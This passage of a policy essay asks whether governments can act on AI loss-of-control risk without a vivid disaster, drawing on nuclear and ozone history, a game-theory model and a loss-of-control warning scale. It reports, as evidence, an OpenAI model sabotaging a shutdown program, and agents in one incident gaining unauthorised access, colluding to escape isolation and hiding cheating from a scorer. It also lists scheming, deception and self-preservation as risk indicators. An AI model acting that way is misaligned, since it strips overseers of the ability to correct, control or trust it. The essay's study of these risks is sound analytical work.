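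Most of these signs take months or years to appear, and a government facing a real emergency can't wait for them. It can choose measures that are easy to undo, such as a pause with an end date, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to extend or lift them.

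## Can governments act without a single vivid signal?

A vivid signal can misdirect policy, and catastrophic AI risk might never produce one. Governments may be able to act without one. With other dangers, leaders have sometimes acted on a prediction because they thought the danger threatened them personally, or because experts they trusted had weighed many smaller pieces of evidence. There is less sign of either with AI.

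### A threat to the people in power

In his essay *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), David Krueger rejects the common view that governments will ignore the danger from AI until an AI system kills people. He is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

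Krueger says that concern about AI has grown throughout the more than 15 years he has followed it, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so smaller events such as the Hugging Face attack can still reach them. Job losses could also create the political will to stop AI development.

He mainly argues that people compare AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could risk waiting for a disaster like Chernobyl because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and a smaller one might not come first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He also compares AI to an alien invasion.

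*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that a smaller disaster may not come first. It argues that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down in time, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. People could then conclude that they only needed to fix that system's particular fault.

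Krueger's argument depends on leaders accepting that AI could kill them. President Trump called the danger a hoax, so he had no personal reason to act on it. Leaders may also expect to leave office before the danger arrives, or trust their own country's engineers to control the AI.

### What governments understood before Hiroshima

Krueger's best historical evidence, that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off, is correct. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a five-kilogram uranium bomb could explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. British officials took the calculation seriously, and the United States eventually spent about $2 billion building a bomb. The first test took place in July 1945.

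But these governments responded by building the weapon. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to discuss international control with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and they refused. Governments began serious talks about limits only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was a vivid signal.

Krueger adds that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority with powers of inspection and said it would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first. This was more than a disagreement about details, because each plan would have left the other side exposed while it took effect. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb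 in 1949.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may understate leaders' reasons to restrain it. A nuclear bomb explodes where its owner sends it, but an uncontrollable AI system would also threaten the country that built it. Nuclear winter is a closer comparison in this respect. In 1983 scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. Nobody has observed this, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had encouraged him to seek arms reductions, though he also had economic reasons. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, also argues that nuclear winter is the better comparison. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments.

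### A reader's objection

A commenter on Krueger's essay wrote that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The commenter added that people find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions. The commenter also doubted that politicians would come to fear AI just because it was in their interest.

The reader did not think a real disaster was necessary, though, and suggested detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, films such as *Slaughterbots*, or a video game. *The Day After* barely changed public opinion about nuclear policy, which is a reason to expect little from fiction, although the film may have affected Reagan.

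The history of the atomic bomb partly supports both sides. Officials did act on an abstract calculation, but they were at war and already afraid that Germany would build the bomb first. The calculation gave them a new reason to act on that fear. For AI, the closest equivalent among many leaders is the fear that a rival country will get ahead, which encourages them to build faster. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can also act on a prediction to prevent harm, as Benedick stressed, but the cost of giving up CFCs was modest.

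### How costly would losing control have to seem?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint that uses game theory to study when two rival states would both choose to stop racing. In its model, each state can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or pause to make it safe. The model assumes that racing brings a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its system, and that pausing removes this risk.

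A state that wins safely gets a value of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Losing control costs both states C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than winning is good. The expected value for state i, facing state j, is:

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

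Here s is the probability that the winner keeps control, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. With σ at 0.1, a state level with its rival would raise its chance from 50 to about 82 percent if it alone raced. The state would have to decide whether that gain is worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

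The table uses the paper's formulas to show how high C must be before two evenly matched states prefer to pause.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each state will pause only if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. A frightening event could therefore move both states above the 1.6 threshold without stopping the race, because each would still need evidence that the other had paused.

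The result also changes when one state is far ahead. Suppose the first row's values apply, except that the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both states made the same choice. If its rival paused, the leader would clearly do better to pause too. If its rival raced, pausing would cut the leader's chance of winning to about 81 percent. Racing would keep that chance at 95 percent, but the 15 percent risk of losing control would reduce its chance of a safe win to about 81 percent too. Pausing is narrowly better in that case even if C is zero, and the advantage grows as C rises. The rival would keep racing against a paused leader until C reached about 3.9.

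Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on the cost they perceive, and that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence is fairly weak. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new AI safety institutes. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. In one of the polls, which YouGov ran in 2023, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about extinction from AI, but YouGov found the same share in June 2025.

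Other assumptions make a pause look easier than it would be. A state that pauses in the model can still win superintelligence safely, so the "moratorium" resembles careful development more than a ban. The result also depends on the 15 percent risk assigned to racing. At 5 percent, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to about 2.9. The researchers also treat C as a fact that both states share and leave differing beliefs to later work, although governments disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

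### Seven indicators and a warning scale

If no single event is likely to persuade governments, they could watch for many smaller signs. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a system for this five months before the Hugging Face attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list behaviours that would suggest a threat, called indicators, then look for evidence that those behaviours are occurring, called indications.

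| Indicator | What observers would look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | A system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to follow its developers' |
| Manipulation | It targets vulnerable users, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | It repeatedly gives people false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions or help that nobody granted |
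| Goal misgeneralisation | It learned the wrong aim, which shows only in new situations |
| Drift | Its good behaviour gradually deteriorates in use |

Researchers had already seen evidence of all seven. In 79 of 100 runs of an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down. Another experiment showed an agent learning the wrong aim. Researchers trained it to collect a coin at the end of each level of a game, but when they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

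The evidence then determines a warning level from 0 to 5, similar to Britain's terrorism threat levels. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents or two indicators in the same system. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people have lost control of the system and cannot correct it.

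The Hugging Face attack is a good test of these definitions. The agents gained access that nobody had granted, worked together to get around their isolation, and tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program. The case arguably shows three indicators and concealment, which suggests Level 4. But in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people could still reverse the situation. OpenAI did stop the agents, which suggests Level 3. A company wanting a lower rating could also argue that the agents were taking a test, since Level 1 includes behaviour seen only in "controlled evaluations", but an attack on another company's servers is hard to call controlled.

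The system is still more informative than a single setting on the Doomsday Clock, because readers can see which indicator changed and challenge the evidence for it. But terms such as "widespread" leave much to judgement, and the indicators do not cover misuse of AI that is working as designed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use. They declined to say which level applied when they published.

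### Two expert bodies

Someone therefore has to interpret the indicators, and governments have to trust whoever does it. Two international groups now review the evidence on AI. One produced the International AI Safety Report 2026, the second edition of a review that followed the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of more than 100 experts, who assessed what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but did not recommend policies. The report's definition of loss of control differs from the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both in the outcomes it covers and in how soon they might happen.

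The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it could also delay a warning about a new danger, which is the problem the report described.

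The panel moved faster after the Hugging Face attack, publishing a short brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, explains that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel blamed neglected security practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

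Panel members also discouraged dramatic language. At an event that day, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI from what they can plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. He said anyone who shouts can expect others to shout back.

The panel's independence is already in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, although The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes members as independent of any company. The two bodies are also a weaker check on each other than Scripps and NOAA are at Mauna Loa, because Bengio leads both.

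### What the ozone panels could do

Industry experts also served on the Montreal Protocol's panels, so links to companies need not ruin an assessment. The treaty required governments to reconsider its limits at least every four years, using the panels' assessments. One panel studied the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost, so it could tell governments which uses of CFCs already had workable substitutes. Governments could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, which bound even countries that voted against the change.

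The AI bodies do much of the first panel's work, and the UN brief did a little of the third's by reviewing incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But their findings do not lead to a binding decision. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a discussion between governments in New York in May 2027, and those governments have no treaty limits to tighten.

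The AI bodies also depend on evidence that companies choose to release, whereas atmospheric scientists could fly their own instruments into the ozone hole. The UN panel's count of about 1,200 agents, for example, matches the one METR and Redwood had already published from OpenAI's records. The Standard reports that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

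The ozone panels are a better guide to strengthening an agreement than to reaching one, because their role came from a treaty that already existed.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Another way to avoid depending on a vivid event is to decide beforehand which test results will require which precautions. Grace recommended this for AI, and Anthropic has tried it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons such as pathogens.

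Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people who had only the internet scored about 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model scored about 63 percent. The internet-only group provided a baseline, which GAO's chatbot tests lacked. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards on the day of release, including filters to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

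The rule held in the sense that Anthropic acted before it was certain. But the company had written the threshold, run the test and interpreted the result itself. About a week before the release, it also narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders.

Loss of control is harder to write into such a rule, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Google DeepMind extended its safety framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them, change them or shut them down.

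A legal threshold does not depend on companies' goodwill, but a new government can remove it. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to report to the government and share safety test results. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The requirement lasted 15 months, until Trump revoked the order.

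An international agreement would be harder for one government to undo. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed". Its account of the call does not specify the thresholds.
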